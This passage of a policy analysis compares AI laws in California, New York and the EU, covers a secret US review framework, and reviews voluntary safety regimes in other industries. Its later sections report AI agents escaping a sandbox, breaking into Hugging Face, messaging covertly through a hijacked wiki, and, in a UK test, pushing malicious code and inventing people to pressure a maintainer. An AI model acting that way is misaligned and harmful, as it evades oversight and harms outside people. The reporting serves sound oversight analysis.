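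New York originally defined large developers by computing power. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

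The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research by accredited universities in the state but has no exemption for open-weight models.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies offer their models in the EU, California and New York:

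- Alder is an American company with $20 billion in revenue. It trained its model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access without publishing the weights.
- Birch is an American start-up with $30 million in revenue. It used only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, partly by training on a larger model's answers, but its model is very good at hacking.
- Cedar is a Chinese company with $3 billion in revenue. It trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download the weights.

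| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety duties, unless the Commission accepts an argument for exemption | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models; safety duties only if the Commission designates the model | Same as Alder |
| SB 53 | All duties | None | All duties, but hard to enforce |
| RAISE Act as amended | All duties | None | All duties, but hard to enforce |

Only the EU can impose safety duties on Birch without changing its law. This flexibility helps if Birch's model is dangerous, but it also gives officials the discretion that critics fear. The California and New York laws give Birch certainty, but they do not cover its model, which may be better at hacking than some models they do cover.

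Publishing weights does not exempt Cedar from the rules. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. In both states, "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model.

It is less clear how the state laws apply if a New York start-up downloads Cedar's model and removes its safeguards. The altered model still exceeds the laws' computing threshold, because the original training counts toward it. But both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and the start-up has used very little. The start-up would probably have no duties, which would leave a company in China as the only one responsible for the model.

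### Why legislators count operations

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Under the law's criteria, a useful definition lets developers tell before training whether the law will apply to them, uses a simple test, and lets outsiders check the answer. Counting operations is simple, and developers can estimate the count in advance because they plan their computing budget before training. They can measure a model's hacking ability only once there is a model to test.

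The revenue threshold protects companies that cannot easily afford lawyers and auditors. In the text AGORA reproduces, California's legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. But revenue is a poor measure of resources for a research company that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing.

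A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date quickly. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. At that rate, a developer's training runs would grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in 17 to 20 months. More companies cross the threshold each year, including some that are well behind the leaders.

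Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a company build a capable model while staying below the limit on training compute. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes that DeepSeek has shown that Chinese labs can produce open models close to the frontier at a fraction of American computing costs. A model can also perform better if it uses more computing power when answering a question, and a limit on training compute does not count that use.

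One remedy is to cover companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended this approach to the federal government in May. The White House instead chose to test models for hacking ability, using classified benchmarks. The law firm Mintz (2026) contrasts this with the states' reliance on computing power. A good benchmark could catch Birch's model, which the states' rules would miss. But Birch could not check a classified result that it thought was wrong.

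#### Models that companies use but do not release

Many duties begin when a company releases a model, although it may already have been using the model internally for months. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their own staff versions with fewer safeguards. These versions may also have access to private code and be able to start training other models.

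The EU and state laws address internal use, but officials learn less about it. The EU requires a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market. Before then, Kwon and Casper say, the main document is the company's general safety framework. California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them or an independent check of the summaries. It also requires developers to describe how they review a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but does not define that term.

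This could favour companies that can afford to wait. If Alder finishes a model in January and uses it to write code until July, it gets six months of benefit before it has to publish a report on the model. A competitor that needs sales immediately has to publish its report in January.

### The federal framework that nobody outside can read

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official said agencies had met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary review framework under Executive Order 14409, but the official would not say what the framework contained. The threshold at which a model falls under the order is classified, as are the benchmarks, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

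Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the three companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text.

Officials went through the framework with companies that afternoon. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. A few small companies may have attended while most did not.

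People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, and nothing in it is to be read as restricting them after release. During a government review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access.

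Alder would therefore probably face a review, and Cedar would not. Birch would have to guess whether its model was state of the art. The limit on employees' access may be the most burdensome part for Alder, because it would lose up to a month of using its best model for its own research. The limit is also one of the few rules that directly address internal use.

#### The campaign to publish it

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them.

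On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation, to Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedures.

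In the White House's first explanation, an official told Axios that the government was not "going to broadcast" the material "to everyone", even if it was unclassified. The administration has also argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

On 30 October the government gave its full legal answer and withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government cited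 national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, companies' commercial secrets, and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice.

The list of withheld records includes 28 messages, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government says these names come from customer lists that the companies submitted in confidence. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still approving individual customers several weeks after they finished the framework.

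Keeping test questions and customer lists secret makes sense, but it is much harder to justify keeping a rival from knowing what "state-of-the-art" means or what happens to its model during a review. The national security exemption also covers only properly classified information, and the official's remark in August suggested that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. There is no publicly known court ruling on the secrecy, and no publicly known release of the framework since October.

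#### Whether leaving out open models helps them

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports two opposing views of how government review affects open-weight developers. One is that they may catch up more easily because they can release models without waiting for a review. The other is that customers may prefer closed models that they think the government has approved. Nolan also reports that some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model for review.

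The effect probably depends on the customer. A games studio has little reason to care about a federal security review, while a bank might require one before it signs a contract. If the definition were published, Cedar would still have no review, but it could tell the bank that the framework did not apply to its model, so the bank would not have to wonder whether Cedar had failed.

### How to tell the effects on competition apart

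A company can fall behind its rivals because a rule costs it more, because a rival learned about the rule earlier, or because officials acted against that company alone. Raising the threshold for coverage can help with the cost, but it doesn't help a company that has never seen the rule. Publishing the rule helps that company, but it would not compensate one whose product officials had taken off the market. Calling all three problems "regulatory capture" can easily lead people to propose the wrong remedy.

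### European rules and delayed releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, has the best figures on how regulation affects what frontier developers sell. GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared their release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

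Of the 375 models, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases (82 per cent). Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The 68 cases seem to count models held back in both places twice, since 11 and 7 per cent of 375 add up to about 68.

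Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies trained on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This finding is weak evidence about the Act's future effects, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

The UK has data protection law broadly similar to the EU's but has had fewer delays, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain the delays in the EU. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators being slower to explain how the law applied to language models. Clearer guidance might therefore have prevented some delays without weakening privacy.

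The most serious delay for users involved Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU as a web app 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model. But European developers could build on it from the day of the American release. The problem has also shrunk, as the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026.

Euronews (2026) reported that the GovAI study showed data protection rules stalling the adoption of AI, but the study measured releases, not how many people or businesses used the models. GovAI also had to infer companies' reasons from public information, and a company that is not ready to launch has an incentive to blame the regulator.

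We cannot tell from the figures whether regulation favours large companies, because all four developers in the study are large. But regulation can affect large companies very differently. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, more than twice the average for the group. If a European start-up won customers while Meta's model was delayed, the law would have hurt a large company and helped a smaller rival, the opposite of what critics of regulation usually predict.

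### Privacy law and market concentration

Better evidence on smaller firms comes from websites that had to adapt to the GDPR. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology firms they used, for example to place advertisements or count visitors. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of these firms for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop smaller firms. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew.

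Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. For three firms with 50, 30 and 20 customers, the total is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If ten of the smallest firm's customers leave the market, the total rises to about 0.43. The largest firm's share rises to 56 per cent, even though it has gained no customers, because the market is smaller.

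This finding supports the fear that a costly rule can strengthen the biggest companies. Websites were choosing suppliers under legal uncertainty, much as a bank might choose a government-reviewed AI model because it seems safer. But most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer among advertising firms. The study also looks at suppliers that a website can drop with a small change to its code, whereas replacing an AI model may take much more work.

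The GDPR applies to firms of all sizes, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose most of their duties only on firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The study therefore supports such thresholds more than it undermines laws that have them.

### What compliance costs an AI developer

There is no publicly known measurement of what SB 53 or the EU AI Act has cost a frontier developer. Sacks's claim that large labs can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones is sound economics, but nobody has shown how large those costs are.

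The state laws may add only modest costs for the leading companies. When California's legislature made safety frameworks compulsory, it found that the major developers were already writing, using and publishing them. The law also allows a company to publish its report as part of a longer document on its model, so the company does not have to write the same thing twice.

New York will charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its new AI office, but the statute does not specify how to calculate the shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would pay $1 million. That would be 0.17 per cent of revenue for a developer with $600 million in revenue and 0.0017 per cent for one with $60 billion. New York could remove the smaller developer's disadvantage by basing the shares on revenue, so that both paid the same percentage. Even so, a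 $1 million charge is unlikely to decide whether a company with $600 million in revenue survives.

Safeguards can cost much more than paperwork, but they do not always burden smaller companies more than large ones. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. If a law required the same of everyone, it would add about $200 million to a $1 billion run and $2 million to a $10 million run, which is the same share of each company's spending. A rule is therefore more likely to protect large companies from competition if it requires a fixed task, such as an audit, than if it requires a safeguard whose cost grows with the model.

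A company can end up worse off by growing just past a revenue threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full set of duties the next year. If these cost $5 million, they would outweigh the extra $2 million in revenue for that year. Few fast-growing companies would turn away customers for this reason, but legislators could avoid the sudden increase in costs by phasing in the duties.

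### Early access and the cost of being singled out

Companies that comment on a draft can point out problems that mainly affect them, and they can prepare before their rivals know what is coming. If Alder learns in July that officials will want a nearly finished model for 30 days, it can plan an October launch around the review. Birch may announce the same launch date, discover in September that officials want to see its model, and have to disappoint its customers.

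Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had this opportunity before the 1 August deadline, but there is no public evidence of how much they benefited. The dates on which each company submitted a model, received an answer and released the model would help measure the benefit. If small developers with comparable models waited much longer, or withdrew more often, the early briefings would look like a serious advantage. Officials could publish the dates without revealing any test questions.

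Being singled out can cost a developer far more than a rule that applies to everyone, because its customers can switch to a competitor that is not affected. In June, the government took only Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days, and customers could move to OpenAI the same afternoon. If every leading developer needs the same audit, customers cannot avoid its cost by switching between them. The same problem arises when a regulator closely watches only one of two competing firms.

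GovAI notes that Europeans lost Fable because of American export controls, and suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to frontier AI than regulation. A European business could reasonably respond by keeping a second supplier, which would prolong Anthropic's loss well beyond the 18 days. It is not publicly known how many customers did so or how many came back.

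## What voluntary and uneven rules do to public safety

No AI law or pledge has lasted long enough for anyone to measure how much harm it has prevented. Chemical companies, carmakers, power companies and nuclear operators have relied on voluntary promises for much longer, and their records suggest that such promises work best when somebody outside the industry can check them and punish a company that breaks them. Most AI promises lack both outside checks and penalties, and in the summer of 2026 several tests of AI models went wrong without anyone stopping them in time.

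### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of the US public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. The industry's main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

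*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by the business scholars King and Lenox, compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The study took the toxic-release figures that federal law requires plants to report and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same line of business.

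The companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. After joining, they improved no faster, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Later research covering the years to 2001 tried to correct for the kind of company that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants.

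The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so looking only at the members would have suggested success. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives one reason members might do little. When an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers, so each company can leave the work to the others.

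The industry responded that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King supports such checks, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties and that effective ones draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The measured failures all predate the outside checks, so they are evidence against unverified promises but not against every voluntary scheme.

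### Carmakers and power companies

In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut. In 2009 the EU replaced the pledge with a law that set a target of 130 grams by 2015 and eventually charged a manufacturer €95 per car for each gram above its limit. New cars averaged about 127 grams in 2013, two years early, and just under 120 in 2015.

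The emissions figures overstate the law's effect. Fuel prices and national taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller engines, and the figures came from laboratory tests. In 2001 cars emitted less than 10 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015 the gap had grown to about 40 per cent, partly because carmakers had learned to pass the test.

A law that rewarded AI companies for good test results could have the same weakness. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes models that behave well in testing and differently in use.

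American power companies also had voluntary standards for keeping the grid running, written by an industry council. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards, but nobody could fine them for it. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards binding, and from June 2007 companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The industry's organisation still writes the standards and a federal regulator approves them, so the binding rules draw on engineers' expertise.

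It is harder to say how much safer the grid became, because blackouts of that size are rare. The Texas freeze of February 2021 illustrates the danger of gaps in the grid's binding rules. After a cold spell in 2011, investigators had recommended that power plants protect their equipment against the cold, but federal standards still did not require this in 2021. During the freeze, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power and over 200 people died.

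### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

The most encouraging example comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include engineers from other plants to inspect and grade each plant, and the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to one or two a year a decade later.

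The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, so INPO cannot take all the credit. But the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged INPO highly successful. King and Lenox give three reasons why it did better than Responsible Care: fewer companies were involved, regulation limited the competition between them, and the commission could punish an operator that ignored its peers. INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

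### When companies mean what they promise

In 2010, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial sites that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had told the government they would police themselves. They found that sites were more likely to follow through where regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. Sites were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

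If the same holds for AI, the government should expect less from the commitments Anthropic made while its best model was under an export order than from commitments a company makes freely and inspectors then check. Applying the finding to AI is a guess, since factory air pollution and frontier models have little in common. But the finding is a reason to prefer routine inspections of every developer to promises obtained from one developer in a crisis.

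The four industries differ from AI, and from each other, in ways that affect whether voluntary promises can work:

| | Companies | What outsiders could measure | Who could punish a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | 130 to 160 members | Toxic releases, reported by law | The trade association, which never expelled anyone |
| European carmakers | About a dozen | Carbon dioxide in a laboratory test | Nobody before the 2009 law |
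| US power grid | More than 1,000 | Power cuts and breaches of standards | Nobody before 2007 |
| US nuclear operators | A few dozen | Unplanned shutdowns, among other things | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Joint Commitment on AI | Six signatories | No agreed measure | Nobody |

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage, because six companies can watch one another more easily than 160 can. But they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, and they lack a strong regulator. CAISI, the federal unit that tests models, gets about $10 million a year from Congress, according to CNAS, while its British counterpart has about $88 million.

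Measurement is a bigger problem. A law required every plant to report its releases, whether or not its owner had joined the voluntary programme, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that the programme was failing. AI companies have no comparable duty to report every loss of control. There may also be little statistical warning of a catastrophe, since the first one could be the worst. Nuclear operators dealt with this partly by counting unplanned shutdowns, most of which hurt nobody. AI companies could similarly count the times a model leaves its test environment.

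AI also moves much faster than the chemical and car industries. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in two years. The chemical industry announced outside verification thirteen years after it launched Responsible Care. European carmakers had ten years to meet their target before anyone could say for certain that they had missed it.

In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI laws asked AI companies to agree on a pact to pace development, with outside verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact should add to legislation rather than replace it, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

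### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the 27 June alert, which is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
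|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI investigates, rebuilds the affected service and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
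| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, Axios reports.

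In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models for hacking ability, and it was running such a test when the agents escaped. The promise included no standard for how closely the company had to monitor the test.

California's SB 53 did not help much either. Jonathan Snow, of the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes a similar but more tentative view. It doubts that the attack showed the increase in catastrophic risk that the law's category for deceptive models requires. The other categories require actual harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, the legislature limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" in late amendments.

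A binding duty might still have changed the outcome, depending on what it required. A report of the attack itself would have come too late for Hugging Face, but a requirement to report early warnings could have been more useful. OpenAI dates the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet to 26 May. If it had noticed at once and had 15 days to report, officials would have known by 10 June, a month before the break-in. They would have needed the skill to understand the report and the power to stop the test. OpenAI would also have had to recognise the warning, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages.

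The strongest case is for a duty to monitor. OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, but saying that a precaution it had not taken would have worked is against its interest. Alerts help only if staff act on them, and in June staff let the test continue. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A law could require other companies to do the same.

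A review before release would probably have missed the danger, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that was mainly responsible. CNAS wants the federal review framework to cover powerful models that companies use only internally.

Legal powers could also have produced a fuller account afterwards. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they covered only 18 days and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general can demand more, but in November, two months after he subpoenaed OpenAI, his office said it was still waiting for answers to detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling.

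### The British government's test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

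Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of all tests. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The institute had also switched off the companies' anti-hacking filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible.

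In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

No company's promise covered this situation very well, because the institute ran the test and chose the settings. Requiring Anthropic to test its models before release would have led to more tests like this one, but a duty on testers might have prevented the incident. The institute now says evaluators should have to justify internet access and should monitor tests as they run, and it is introducing both changes itself.

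Outside testers contributed to other incidents too. Anthropic traced four of its own incidents to tests built by a single partner, in which a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Nolan reports that an error by the testing company Irregular led to Meta's. Several proposals in Congress would send more models to outside evaluators, so they would need to set standards for evaluators as well as developers.

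Learning from disclosure also has limits. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, and the misconduct in the British test started on 25 July. Four days may have been too short for one organisation's warning to change another's tests. The institute admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to message one another. The public learned of it months later from Reuters. OpenAI may have had a binding duty to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when.

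If OpenAI filed soon after discovering the incident, the law worked, and officials knew about it long before the public did. If it filed only after journalists had the story, the reporting duty achieved little. The AI Office had no power to enforce that duty until August, so a late report would be stronger evidence about rules without penalties than about binding rules in general.

### Restricting one model when others are as good

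Uneven rules can also affect safety because people can switch to a model that isn't restricted. Suppose 100 people would use a model to attack computer systems this month, and the government takes it offline. If 80 of them use a rival's model instead, the restriction stops at most 20. It could even lead to more harm if the rival's model has weaker safeguards. People who were using the restricted model to find and repair flaws would also lose access to it.

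There is some evidence for the first step of this argument. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market during the June shutdown of Fable 5, and Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could produce the results that had worried officials. Nobody has published figures on misuse of other models during those 18 days, so any claim that would-be attackers switched is an inference.

#### Open-weight models

The same reasoning applies to models that the rules leave out. The federal review framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, Nolan writes, worry Washington most. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. So there is good evidence that capable alternatives exist or are close, but no public evidence that rules on closed models have pushed dangerous users towards open ones. People also choose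 open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

A rule with this gap can still be worth having. If open models are four months behind, safeguards on the leading closed models give software makers about four months to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with a model that has no safeguards. The benefit disappears if software makers do not use that time, or if open models catch up.

### Whether companies that disclose problems suffer for it

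Arnold and Llerena argue that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. After it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it and others told it to preserve documents. California's attorney general subpoenaed it about a week after it disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

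When California sued in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", CBS News reports. The figure came from what OpenAI had told his office. A company that had never searched its old tests would have had no such figure to give him.

The scrutiny of OpenAI is not unfair, because its agents did more damage than any other company's in the public incidents, and a regulator can hardly ignore an admission. But other companies can see that scrutiny followed OpenAI's admission, and a lawyer might well advise them to search less thoroughly for incidents of their own.

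It is less clear that companies are hiding more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents within about two weeks of OpenAI, and OpenAI kept disclosing new ones after the first subpoena. Anthropic used its own model to search for incidents in 9.2 million transcripts of past tests. But OpenAI's first disclosure came after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by CNAS, says that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while those that stay inside a company can remain secret. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

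A company's silence about failures is weak evidence of safety. In July, KQED listed Meta among the companies that had not disclosed a failure of this kind, and warned that these companies might still have had one. Meta disclosed one about two weeks later.

The extra scrutiny of companies that come forward is therefore well documented, but its effect on what they disclose is still only inferred. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce the problem, because a report would no longer make one company look unusually honest or careless. Legislators could also let companies combine their reports and remove names before sending them to the government, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. The EU has taken a smaller step with the Commission's statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under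 the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but the Commission can still investigate.

### Fast action against one model

An authority that waited until it could treat every company alike might act too late. The British test is the clearest evidence that quick, narrow action can limit harm. The institute stopped all the related runs and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, without first finding out whether other laboratories had the same problem. Had it not acted, the agent might well have tried again, since it had been considering a new false identity so that it could continue.

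Governments have acted quickly too, but the benefits are harder to see. Nobody has shown that the June order against Anthropic's models or OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra prevented an attack. Either decision may still have helped, since prevented attacks usually can't be counted. In the example of the 100 attackers, the 20 who could not switch might include the one who would have done the most damage.

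Restricting a model quickly is most valuable when it is well ahead of its rivals, because few people can then find a substitute. That lead may last only weeks. Officials who restrict one model could use that time to run the same tests on its closest competitors, then extend the restriction to any that are equally dangerous or lift it if it protects nobody.
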